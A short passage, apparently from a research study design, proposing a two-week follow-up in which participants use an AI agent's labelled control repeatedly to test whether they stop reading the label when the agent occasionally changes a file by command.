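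A single session can't show whether people stop reading the label. To find out, the researchers could have some participants use the control 20 times over two weeks and then repeat the predictions and the two requests. The agent would change a file through a command in only a few of the sessions.
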